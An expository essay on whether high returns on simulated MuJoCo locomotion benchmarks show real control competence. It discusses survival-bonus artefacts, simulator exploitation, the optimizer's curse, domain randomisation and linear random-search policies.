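# Do high returns on simulated locomotion benchmarks measure control competence?

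## What locomotion benchmarks score and what control competence means

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. In simulated locomotion, the controller moves a simulated legged body, and most of the reward is for moving forward. Since 2016, researchers have compared learning methods on a small set of these tasks, and they often argue for a new method based on the total reward its controllers receive. People who work on control disagree about what a high total shows.

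### One task in detail

HalfCheetah is a good first example because its rules are short. The body is a flat animal with a torso, a head, one front leg and one back leg. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can run, jump or tip over but cannot fall sideways.

The learned controller, called a policy, maps sensor readings to motor commands. In HalfCheetah, according to the *Half Cheetah* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, the policy receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. It returns six numbers between -1 and 1, which set the torques (turning forces) at the thighs, shins and feet. The physics engine used for these tasks, MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), then computes the resulting motion and contact forces, including the force on a foot when it meets the floor. The policy then gets new readings, and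 the cycle repeats every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and never ends early, whatever position the cheetah gets into. One run of a policy is called a rollout.

The reward at each step is the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared commands. The return is the total over the episode. Speed is distance divided by 0.05 seconds, so when one adds up the steps all the intermediate positions cancel, and what remains is

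return = 20 × (metres covered) − 0.1 × (sum of all squared commands).

The second term cannot exceed 600, since six commands at full strength subtract 0.6 per step. A return of 5,000 therefore means that the cheetah covered between 250 and 280 metres in 50 seconds. The return depends only on distance and effort, so it would be the same if the cheetah had slid that far on its back with the same effort.

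The other standard bodies follow the same pattern. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a single leg that moves in a plane, with 11 readings and three torques. Walker2d has two legs and also moves in a plane. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions, as does Humanoid, a figure with arms and legs, 17 torques and, in the current version, 348 readings. These four differ from HalfCheetah in two ways that affect the score. The episode ends when the body falls, and the policy receives a fixed reward, the survival bonus, for every step before that.

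### Where the tasks came from

Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa published the MuJoCo physics engine in 2012. Some of the simulated bodies used in the benchmarks are at least as old. HalfCheetah goes back to Paweł Wawrzyński's 2007 work on a cat-like robot, Hopper to a 2011 paper by Erez and colleagues, and Humanoid to a 2012 paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov. None of them was originally designed to test modern reinforcement learning. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field in control-engineering terms, Recht (2018) points out that Tassa and colleagues designed the locomotion tasks to demonstrate a planner. This type of controller uses a model of the physics to simulate a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again.

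The tasks became a benchmark in 2016. Researchers working on video games already had a shared collection of Atari games, but those working on continuous control, where commands are quantities such as torques rather than button presses, had nothing comparable. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) complained in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that this made progress hard to quantify, and they released rllab, a suite of 31 tasks including the locomotion tasks. The same year, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) released *OpenAI Gym*, which put a set of MuJoCo robot tasks, a few of them adapted from rllab, behind a common programming interface. They added version numbers to keep results comparable and a website with scoreboards.

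The tasks have since gone through versions 0 to 5, which repaired the code but hardly changed the bodies. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the announcement of the current version, the Farama Foundation's maintainers date the models to about 2012 and describe them as "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". They also say that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers use the tasks and that good current learning algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can solve even the hardest of them. The foundation still recommends version 5 to new users and keeps version 4 available so that others can reproduce older results.

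### What a Humanoid earns by standing still

The survival bonus can produce returns that look like evidence of walking even when the simulated robot doesn't walk. In Humanoid-v1, the bonus is 5 per step and an episode has 1,000 steps. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) calculate in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a Humanoid that stands still for the whole episode collects 5,000, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it topples forward at the very end, it gets slightly more than 5,000.

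Other researchers had used return thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 to decide when an algorithm had learned the task. A policy can reach 2,500 by keeping the body up for half the episode. The threshold of 5,280, from *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017), is 280 more than a policy earns by keeping the body up for the whole episode. Under the settings on the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page for version 5 (a forward weight of 1.25 and steps of 0.015 seconds), that 280 corresponds to 0.28 per step, or a forward speed of about 0.22 metres per second. At that shuffling pace, the body would travel about 3.4 metres in the 15-second episode. A policy would have to move a little faster to offset the penalties for effort and hard contact, which this calculation leaves out.

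Another Humanoid could reach the same return of 5,280 by running at three metres per second, earning 8.75 per step, and falling after nine seconds. The same return can therefore come from a body that barely moves or from one that moves fast but cannot stay up.

Rajeswaran and colleagues set the 5,280 threshold at about 90% of the final score of their own simplest policy and checked by eye that policies at that level were proficient, so their policies may well have walked. Anyone who reuses the threshold without watching the policies cannot assume the same, because a policy can score 5,280 with very little locomotion. Training does sometimes produce policies that score by standing still. Duan and colleagues had already listed staying at the origin among the places where training gets stuck. Mania and colleagues reported that the bonus led their own method, a form of random search, to policies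 that stood motionless for a thousand steps, so they removed the bonus from the reward during training and restored it for evaluation. Their threshold was 6,000, which an earlier group had also chosen. By the same conversion, 6,000 requires about 0.8 metres per second over a full episode, which is at least slow walking if the body stays up throughout.

### Control competence

One could repair the bonus and still not know whether a policy controls its body well. To say what is missing it helps to borrow the notation in which Recht states the problem:

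x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t)).

Here x is the state of the body, u is the command from the policy, e is a random disturbance, and f is the rule that turns these into the next state. The policy must maximize the expected sum of rewards.

A benchmark fixes nearly everything in this equation. The rule f is one version of one physics engine simulating one body. The disturbance e is absent from the standard tasks, where the only randomness is in the starting state, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The starting state x(0) is a single pose with a little noise added, at most 0.01 on each coordinate for the Humanoid. The return is an average over this narrow set of conditions.

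Control competence here means the ability to keep producing the intended motion when those conditions change. The body may start from an unusual pose (a different x(0)), or somebody may push it (a nonzero e). Switching to a heavier torso, a different physics engine or a real robot changes f. Calling a policy a competent walker is therefore a testable prediction about how it will behave in situations that did not enter its score. Competence also comes in degrees, since a hard enough push will knock down any walker, including a human.

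Rajeswaran and colleagues showed that a policy can earn a high return without much competence. Their walker walked very well when it started upright and close to its usual stride, but after a small perturbation it fell and could not get up. Their snake-like swimmer could not turn after they changed its heading. They attributed these failures to the benchmark's narrow range of starting states, which limits a policy's practice to the path it normally takes.

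The walker in that case fell in the same engine in which it had learned to walk, so simulation error played no part. Simulator exploitation is a different failure, in which a policy gains reward from errors in the engine. A physics engine has to approximate, above all at contacts, and the approximations produce behaviour that real bodies do not show (engine artefacts). Suppose an engine lets a foot sink a fraction of a millimetre into the floor and then pushes it out with slightly more energy than it brought in, which cannot happen on a real floor. A policy that taps the floor at the right rhythm gains extra speed, and training will favour the tapping because the reward depends on the distance covered and not on how the policy covered it. The resulting policy could be very robust inside its own engine, recovering from pushes and coping with odd starting poses, and still be useless anywhere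 else.

By the same standard, the motionless Humanoid reflects a flaw in the reward rather than an exploit of the simulator, because a real robot could also stand still for 15 seconds.

### Two claims that rest on the same number

A reader may take a high return reported in a paper as evidence that the policy controls this particular body well, or that the algorithm that found the policy is a good one. Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the other.

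If a HalfCheetah policy falls over when it is run in a second physics engine, that counts heavily against the policy. The algorithm that trained it may still have learned faster than its rivals, whose policies might have fallen too. If a far simpler method gets the same return, there is less reason to credit the more elaborate algorithm, but this doesn't change how well the policies walk.

Brockman and colleagues, who created Gym, did not want researchers to compare algorithms by final return alone. They argued that anyone can raise the final score by using more computation, so comparing final scores measures computing resources more than algorithms. They wanted researchers to also report sample complexity, which is how much experience an algorithm needs, for instance the number of episodes before its average return passes a threshold. This is sensible, but somebody has to pick the threshold,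 which brings back the problem with the Humanoid. If a policy can pass the threshold by standing up and leaning forward, the episode count measures how quickly an algorithm learns to stand, so the flaw in return as a measure of policies also affects the comparison of algorithms.

### The dispute

After Mania, Guy and Recht matched the best published results using random search and linear controllers, Recht concluded that the tasks were considerably easier than people had believed, and that a field with only a few simulated benchmarks will overfit to them. The benchmarks also seemed to him "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning reasonable walking policies.

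Recht offered this last sentence as an impression, prefacing it with "it does seem like", and did not identify an approximation that any particular policy used. There is still a good argument for it. The return has no term that separates a metre gained by stepping from a metre gained through a simulator artefact, and training searches for whatever gives the most metres. If the engine contains an easy source of speed, a strong enough search should find it, and a better algorithm will find it sooner, so high scores would deserve the most suspicion.

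Recht also observed that the 2012 planner, working with the same kind of simulated humanoid, produced walking that looked considerably better to him than the gaits of popular reinforcement learning methods. MuJoCo evidently allows reasonable walking. If learned policies move strangely in it, part of the explanation must be the reward and the way the algorithms search, so odd motion by itself is weak evidence that a policy exploits the physics engine.

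The opposing view is that this criticism holds the tasks to a standard they were never built to meet. They are inexpensive tests of learning methods. Every algorithm controls the same body on the same flawed simulated floor, so if one learns to move forward with a tenth of the experience, the algorithm accounts for the difference, which is useful to know before risking an expensive robot. Finding a rhythm for six joints that covers 250 metres is a hard search problem whether or not the rhythm would work on asphalt. This view fits the aims stated in 2016, when Duan and colleagues wanted to measure progress in algorithms and Brockman and colleagues wanted "good benchmarks on which to compare algorithms". Even Mania and colleagues allowed that simulated control problems can, in principle, be used for beta testing new ideas.

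This defence is strong, but it gives up the claim about the policy altogether. Anyone who relies on it cannot also cite a high return as a sign that reinforcement learning has mastered walking. Researchers have not always been so strict. Rajeswaran and colleagues observed in 2017 that the field regarded success on these tasks as a "proof of concept", and they named the control of physical systems as one of the aims of recent work. The defence also assumes that an algorithm which learns fastest on Ant or Humanoid will tend to learn fastest on problems somebody has an independent reason to care about, which the scores cannot establish. If the winning algorithm leads because it is better at finding artefacts, its lead on the benchmark is real but will not help on a robot.

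## Why the best score in a simulator overstates real performance

A statistical argument supports part of Recht's suspicion about engine approximations, even if no one has found the approximation. It applies whenever people use an imperfect measurement to pick the best of many options.

One can split a policy's return in the simulator into two parts:

simulated return = real return + engine error.

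A policy's simulated return is the sum of its real return and an engine error. The real return is what the same policy would collect, under the same reward, on a physical copy of the body. The engine error is the difference between the simulated and real returns, and it is positive for some policies and negative for others. Training has access only to the simulated return, so a policy can score highest because it walks well or because the engine error raises its score, and usually for both reasons. The top policy's error is therefore positive on average, even if the errors average zero across all policies.

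Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In the paper's simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler (2007) redid a faulty simulation in a correction to the paper and confirmed that the expected shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, because a clearly better option can rank first without help from error.

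### An example with 100 policies

Suppose training produces 100 candidate policies whose real returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation (spread) of 1, in arbitrary units. The engine errors are also normally distributed, with a spread of 2, and are independent of the real returns. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 standard deviations as the expected distance between the smallest and largest of 100 normal draws. By symmetry, the largest is on average half that distance, or 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean.

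Variances of independent quantities add, so the simulated returns have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and the winner looks 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 units better than the average candidate. Real differences make up one fifth of the variance. When both quantities are normally distributed, the same fraction of the winner's lead is real, so on a robot it would be 1.1 units better than average, and the other 4.5 units are error.

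| Spread of engine error | Winner's lead in simulation | Winner's lead in reality | Correlation of simulated and real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Of the policies that win in each simulator, the one from the least accurate simulator has the highest score and the worst real performance. A winner's real lead is always 2.51 times the correlation between simulated scores and real performance.

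Testing more policies raises both the best policy's measured lead over the average and its real lead, but slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of n normal draws as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is 2.5 for a hundred draws and 4.9 for a million. With an error spread of 2, the best of a million policies would score 10.9 units above average but really be only 2.2 units better. The larger search does find a policy that really walks better, which counts in the benchmarks' favour, but four fifths of the extra score is error.

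### Simulation optimisation bias

None of this depends on normal distributions. Write Ĵ(θ) for the estimated return of policy θ. In any one set of estimates, the highest is at least as high as the estimate for θ, whichever policy θ is. This remains true after averaging over many sets of estimates, and it holds for the truly best policy as well, so

E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)].

The expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of the expectations.

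Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought this result from the optimisation literature into robot learning. They use domain randomisation, which means that they vary masses, friction coefficients, time delays and similar settings of the simulator during training. J(θ) is a policy's expected return over the whole distribution of settings, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average return over the n settings drawn for training. They call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimisation bias:

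bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

It is zero only if the same policy comes out best for every draw of the settings, and it tends to shrink as n grows. In the 100-policy example with an error spread of 2, the corresponding figure is the winner's score minus the real return of the best candidate, or 5.6 − 2.5 = 3.1. The winner's score exceeds its own real return by more, 4.5, because the winner usually isn't the best candidate.

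Computing the bias would require the true optimum, which nobody has. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate the optimality gap, the amount by which a given policy falls short of the best possible one. Their estimate compares the policy with the best policy for the same n settings:

Ĝₙ(θ) = max Ĵₙ − Ĵₙ(θ).

On average this exceeds the true gap by exactly the bias, so it is conservative. To apply it, they train a candidate policy on one set of random simulators. They then train several reference policies, each starting from the candidate, on fresh sets, and measure how much each reference outperforms the candidate on the reference's own simulators. A large difference means a policy can still gain a lot by fitting one particular set, so they repeat the procedure with more simulators until an upper confidence bound on the gap falls below a chosen threshold.

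Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two real balancing machines, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball centred and a cart that has to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single fixed simulator had solved the simulated tasks, but on the real machines they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball. Most policies trained in randomised simulators worked on the machines. Neither machine has feet that strike the floor, so the trials are weak evidence about simulator errors at such contacts. The estimate also assumes that the real machine belongs to the distribution of simulators, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee.

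### Errors that a learner can find

In the 100-policy example, each policy's error is random, but learning algorithms build on whatever raises the return. Once a policy gains slightly from tapping the floor, further training will improve the tapping, and the error can grow far larger than a normal distribution would produce.

If a few policies exploit flaws in the simulator, a larger search can produce a much higher score without finding a policy that walks any better. Suppose that one policy in 10,000 has an exploit worth 50 units, whatever its real quality. A search through 100 policies will almost certainly miss the exploit, and its winner will score about 5.6 and really be 1.1 units better than average. A search through a million policies will find about 100 with the exploit. The best of those will score about 56, ten times as much, but it will also really be 1.1 units better than average.

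In another respect, the example exaggerates the bias, because similar policies share errors. A thousand variants of one gait touch the floor in nearly the same way, so the physics engine's error is nearly the same for all of them, and choosing among them adds little bias. But a shared error can favour one family of gaits over another, and running more episodes will not average it away.

A shared error can also be negative. If the simulated floor is more slippery than a real one, every policy, including the winner, may score below its real return. Selection tends to make the winner's error higher than the average policy's, but for a particular engine that error may still be negative.

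### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Choosing between policies requires only their order, so a simulator whose only error was adding 1,000 to every return would still rank them correctly. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, treat choosing a policy for a real robot as predicting a ranking. When they trained a walking policy for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the average reward climbed and then levelled off with noisy oscillations. This leaves an engineer with many late versions of the policy that have similar rewards, and they write that in practice people choose among them by trial and error. They argue that a simulator preserves the real order only under restrictive conditions on how closely it resembles reality.

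The correlations in the table give a rough idea of how often the simulator puts two randomly chosen policies in the correct order. At a correlation of 0.45, it does so about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.89, it does so about 85% of the time.

These figures depend on which policies one compares. If the better simulator, with its error spread of 0.5, is used only on policies that already walk well, the spread of real returns might be only 0.25. The error spread is then twice the spread of real returns, and the correlation falls back to 0.45. (It would fall less if the good walkers had similar gaits and shared most of their error.) A simulator could therefore reliably separate walkers from fallers and still be a poor guide to which of two good walkers is better. Papers that announce a new best score are usually comparing good walkers.

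### Jakobi's noise

Roboticists ran into simulator exploitation well before the current benchmarks. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved robot controllers in simulation, breeding small neural networks from the best scorers over many generations. One of the researchers, Nick Jakobi, proposed adding noise to every feature of the simulation that a controller should not rely on.

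The idea came partly from an experiment in which too much simulated noise made a robot's behaviour match the simulation less closely. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, in simulations with no noise, the amount of noise they had measured on the robot, and double that amount. They then ran the controllers on the robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores were 6.2, 8.0 and 6.8 for obstacle avoidance, and 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 for light seeking. These numbers are rough because the scoring was subjective and each average covers only five controllers.

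The individual failures are clearer evidence. One controller from the noiseless simulation circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. On the real robot no turn was exact, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things. A light seeker from the double-noise simulation depended on the excess noise. When it faced the lamp squarely, its two sensors received too little light to drive the robot forward, but in simulation the noise occasionally lifted both readings over the threshold. With less noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

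Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that controllers must not be able to rely on a simulator's noise. He distinguishes the base set, the real interactions that the behaviour needs, from implementation aspects, which are in the simulation only because the program needs some value there. Implementation aspects should vary randomly between trials, not just within them. A controller that depends on them will then do well in some trials and badly in others, so selecting for controllers that do well in every trial will eliminate it. The base set should vary too, but only by about as much as the designer thinks the model differs from reality, because no reliable controller evolves if the variation is too large.

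In one of Jakobi's experiments, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, detect a light on one side and turn to that side at a T-junction. Jakobi did not model the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, he moved it into a second corridor, facing the wall. Wherever the missing junction would have affected the sensors, he made them return high, low or random values, depending on the trial. The evolved controllers worked robustly in a real maze.

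In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi later applied the method to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors and reported perfect transfer of the evolved controllers. His simulation was accurate only for successful walking. It wrongly let legs in the air push the body along, but the push got weaker the higher the leg was. A controller therefore went fastest by lifting each leg high on its return stroke, as a real walker must, so exploiting the simulation's error led to correct walking.

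### What randomisation cannot reach

Domain randomisation rests on the same reasoning. It makes an exploit that always worked in the simulator work only some of the time, though it does not make the engine more accurate. This removes the bias from a given error if training varies the quantity that the error depends on, over a range that includes the real value, and with enough draws that the policy cannot fit each one separately. For example, such training eliminates a gait that works only at one exact friction coefficient.

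Randomising a simulator's parameters does not remove an error that every version shares. A hundred versions of MuJoCo with different friction coefficients all compute contacts the same way, so if a foot gains energy from tapping the floor in one version, it may do so in all of them. With enough versions, the bias that Muratore and colleagues define would fall to zero even if the winning policy got its speed from the tapping, because that bias compares the winner only with the average over randomised simulators.

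Randomisation can also replace one error with another, as it did for the light seeker that relied on noise. A policy trained on a badly chosen distribution fits that distribution instead of the robot. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019), policies trained with an optimised distribution performed on average 102% better on a Hopper task and 80% better on a Walker task than policies trained with the initial one. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes methods that adjust the distribution to maximise the policy's return on the real robot. These methods reduce the guesswork, but they need real trials, which people use simulators in large part to avoid.

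How much this matters for HalfCheetah or Humanoid depends on the size of the engine error relative to the real differences between policies, which we can't determine from simulated scores alone. If the two spreads in the first row of the table were swapped, so that real returns had a spread of 2 and errors a spread of 1, the simulated returns would have the same distribution and the winner would again look 5.6 units better than average, but 4.5 of those units would be real. Training more policies in the same engine would not distinguish the two cases. That requires measuring the same policies a second time, in another engine or on a robot.

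## Linear policies and random search on the MuJoCo tasks

Researchers can also examine a benchmark within its own physics engine by finding out how simple a policy can be and still earn a high return. In 2017 and 2018, two groups replaced the usual neural network with a linear policy, about the simplest feedback controller possible, and matched most of the best published returns. This result is the basis for Recht's remark that the tasks were easier than people had believed.

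A linear policy computes each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings:

u = Mx.

Hopper has 11 readings and three torques, so training means finding the 33 numbers in M. HalfCheetah needs 17 × 6 = 102, and the current Humanoid 348 × 17 = 5,916. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size, has about 72,000 parameters for HalfCheetah. A linear policy also has no clock and no memory, so any back-and-forth swing of the cheetah's legs arises because the torques move the legs, which changes the readings, which changes the torques.

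### Natural gradients and radial-basis policies

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies on the five bodies already described and on Swimmer, the snake-like one. They used a policy gradient method. The policy adds random noise to its commands, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm estimates a gradient g, the direction in which to change the weights so that commands that led to more reward than expected become more likely. A natural gradient also corrects for the fact that the same change can matter a great deal in one weight and hardly at all in another. With θ for the weights, each update is

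θ ← θ + √(δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

The matrix F measures how strongly the weights affect the distribution of commands. The constant δ, kept at 0.05 for every task, limits how much the policy's behaviour changes in one update.

They also tried a slightly richer policy, which they call an RBF (radial basis function) policy. It turns the readings s into a set of features,

yᵢ = sin(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼsⱼ / ν + φᵢ),

and then applies a linear policy to the features. The numbers P and φ are random and never change, and ν is a fixed scale, so training still adjusts only one layer of weights.

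| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The last column gives the returns of networks trained with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), then a standard algorithm, as listed on the OpenAI Gym website in February 2017. The RBF policy scores higher than the networks on five of the six tasks with exploration noise switched off for the final test, and on three with it left on. The linear policy beats the networks only on Swimmer, but on Hopper and Humanoid it comes within 1%.

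Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too limited to show which type of policy is better, not that linear policies are the best choice for walking robots.

They then made the tasks harder. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, the swimmer and ant started facing in random directions, and a fall no longer ended the episode. For the hopper and the walker, the reward became forward speed minus penalties for effort and for having the torso at the wrong height. They also changed physical parameters such as mass and joint torque, because most of the tasks are easy with a powerful enough body.

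On the new walker task, the type of policy did matter. An RBF policy with 500 features scored highest and a neural network came second. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait.

To test robustness, they pushed the hopper and the walker for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, then measured how far each body travelled. No policy had met such disturbances in training. They compared policies trained on the standard task, on the same task without early termination, and from varied starting states. Varied starting states helped most, and RBF policies coped better than linear ones. The linear and RBF policies had similar standard returns on most of the tasks, so this is direct evidence that the standard return leaves out something important about a policy. The evidence covers only three bodies that move in simple ways, and pushes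 along the direction of travel are a mild test.

### Augmented random search

A policy gradient method explores by adding noise to every command. One can instead add noise to the policy's weights once before each episode. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) did this with neural networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Each processor had to send the others only one number per episode, the return, so the researchers could spread the work over 1,440 processors and solve the Humanoid task in ten minutes. However, the method needed up to ten times as much simulated experience as TRPO to match its results on the MuJoCo tasks.

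Mania and colleagues combined this kind of search with linear policies and simplified it further. Their algorithm, augmented random search (ARS), starts with every weight in M at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random tables of numbers, δ₁ to δ_N, each the same size as M.
2. For each table, run one episode with the weights M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number.
3. Rank the tables by the better of their two returns and keep the best b.
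4. Move M towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt.

Writing r for the return of an episode and δ₍ₖ₎ for the k-th best table, the last step is

M ← M + α/(bσ_R) · Σₖ [r(M + νδ₍ₖ₎) − r(M − νδ₍ₖ₎)] δ₍ₖ₎,

where the sum runs from 1 to b, α sets the step size and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b returns.

Suppose N is 3 and b is 2. Adding δ₁ gives a return of 900 and subtracting it gives 500. The corresponding returns are 300 and 400 for δ₂, and 120 and 100 for δ₃. The algorithm drops δ₃. The other four returns have a standard deviation of 228, so M moves by 0.88α along δ₁ (400 divided by 228 and by 2) and by 0.22α in the direction opposite to δ₂. The calculation does not use the individual readings, commands or rewards within an episode.

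Dividing by σ_R keeps the steps at a reasonable size. As a Humanoid policy improves, the returns spread out, because a small change to a good policy's weights can make the Humanoid fall early. Mania and colleagues estimate that without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

The version that learned the Humanoid task also normalises each reading by subtracting its average so far and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps a reading that ranges from 90 to 100 from outweighing one that ranges from -1 to 1. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the Humanoid task without normalisation.

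### Returns and their limits

The best linear policy for Humanoid had an average return of 11,600, and the best for Walker2d had 11,389. Both returns were higher than any Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. At most 5,000 of the Humanoid return is survival bonus. Under the reward settings used earlier, earning the other 6,600 requires an average forward speed of at least 5.3 metres per second, a fast run.

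These are the best results from all the settings they tried. For comparisons with other algorithms, they averaged over three seeds, as was common, and chose the settings that did best on those seeds. ARS needed fewer episodes than TRPO to reach the thresholds that Rajeswaran and colleagues had set on HalfCheetah (1,707 against 4,250) and Ant (20,800 against 73,500), but more on Walker2d (24,000 against 14,250).

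The next table shows the highest average return each method reached within a fixed number of simulator steps. The competing methods are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its commands.

| Task | Steps | ARS | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO, about 2,300 |
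| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO, about 1,900 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO, about 3,500 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC, about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC, about 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC, about 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC, about 2,500 |

On HalfCheetah, SAC more than doubled the return of ARS from the same amount of experience. Even the best linear policy from any setting reached only 6,722 on that task. No such comparison exists for the Humanoid, the hardest body, because SAC's results come from a different version of the task. The record Humanoid return of 11,600 therefore doesn't show how ARS compares with SAC, its strongest rival.

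Mania and colleagues estimated the rival algorithms' returns from plots in the original papers instead of running the algorithms themselves. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of their paper, they argue that other people's results are notoriously hard to reproduce, so the published figures present earlier work as favorably as possible. That seems fair. A more serious difference is that ARS trained without the survival bonus and the rivals trained with it, so the algorithms learned from different rewards.

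ARS reached a Humanoid return of 6,000 with about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 for the method of Salimans and colleagues. Mania and colleagues could therefore repeat the training with 100 new seeds, keeping the settings they had chosen on the original three. ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks and 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the failed runs only needed more training. Others had settled into a poor gait, such as a Humanoid hopping on one leg.

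ARS had looked considerably more reliable than this on three seeds, especially on Walker2d. Part of the reason is the optimizer's curse: settings that happen to suit three seeds will look better on those seeds than on new ones. In the conference version, Mania and colleagues emphasize this finding more than the high returns. They call the usual assessment of performance on these benchmarks optimistic and use their own method as the example.

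They also object to how researchers count experience. Dropping the worst directions (step 3) cut the episodes ARS needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000, but neither figure includes the episodes used to test versions and settings. Most rival algorithms have more settings to adjust than ARS, so their published counts may leave out even more episodes.

### Reruns since 2018

These results date from early 2018, about two months after SAC was introduced. In *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with three evolution strategies. These also search by changing the weights at random, but they adapt the size of the random changes during the search, and two of them also adapt the shape. Wong and colleagues ran PPO and SAC themselves, with both their usual networks and linear policies, using five seeds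 each.

The pattern was much the same as in 2018. On Swimmer, linear policies learned faster than the neural networks and earned higher returns. On HalfCheetah they beat PPO, but SAC beat every other method. The networks were clearly better only on the hardest MuJoCo tasks. Wong and colleagues conclude that either the common benchmarks are too simple or the usual methods are needlessly complicated. Their comparison favours random search in some respects, because they allowed it up to ten times as many simulator steps and removed the survival bonus during its training.

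Nobody appears to have compared linear random search with the algorithms of 2025 and 2026, though researchers still test new algorithms on the same simulated robots. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) uses Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant with randomised masses, damping, friction and motor strength, but none of its five baselines is a linear policy.

Such a baseline would change the interpretation of some recent results. *CAE* (2025), which adds an exploration method to existing algorithms, reports substantially higher returns for SAC and TD3 on Swimmer after a million steps. In 2018, linear random search passed a return of 325 on an older version of Swimmer after 100 episodes, or about 100,000 steps. A large gain over SAC and TD3 on Swimmer may therefore reflect their unusually poor performance on an easy task.

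*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that competing algorithms of its type fail on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and concludes that rewarding randomness is important for controlling complex bodies. Linear policies had already done well on all three tasks without such a reward, though often with far more experience. The failures may be due more to those particular algorithms than to the bodies.

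### Does a simple policy mean an easy task?

It isn't safe to conclude, as the sceptical argument does, that a task is easy because a linear policy is enough for it, or that a high score means little because the task is easy.

Control engineers would not see a linear policy as a sign that a problem is trivial, because a problem can be worth solving even if its solution is a small table of numbers. The linear quadratic regulator is a classical example. The next state is a linear function of the current state and command plus noise, and the controller must keep a quadratic cost low. If the engineer knows the dynamics, the best possible policy, under mild conditions, is exactly u = Kx, where u is the command, x is the state and K is a table of numbers, so a neural network could at best match it. This doesn't explain why linear policies can make legged robots run, because, as Recht notes, a legged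 robot's equations of motion change whenever a part of it touches something.

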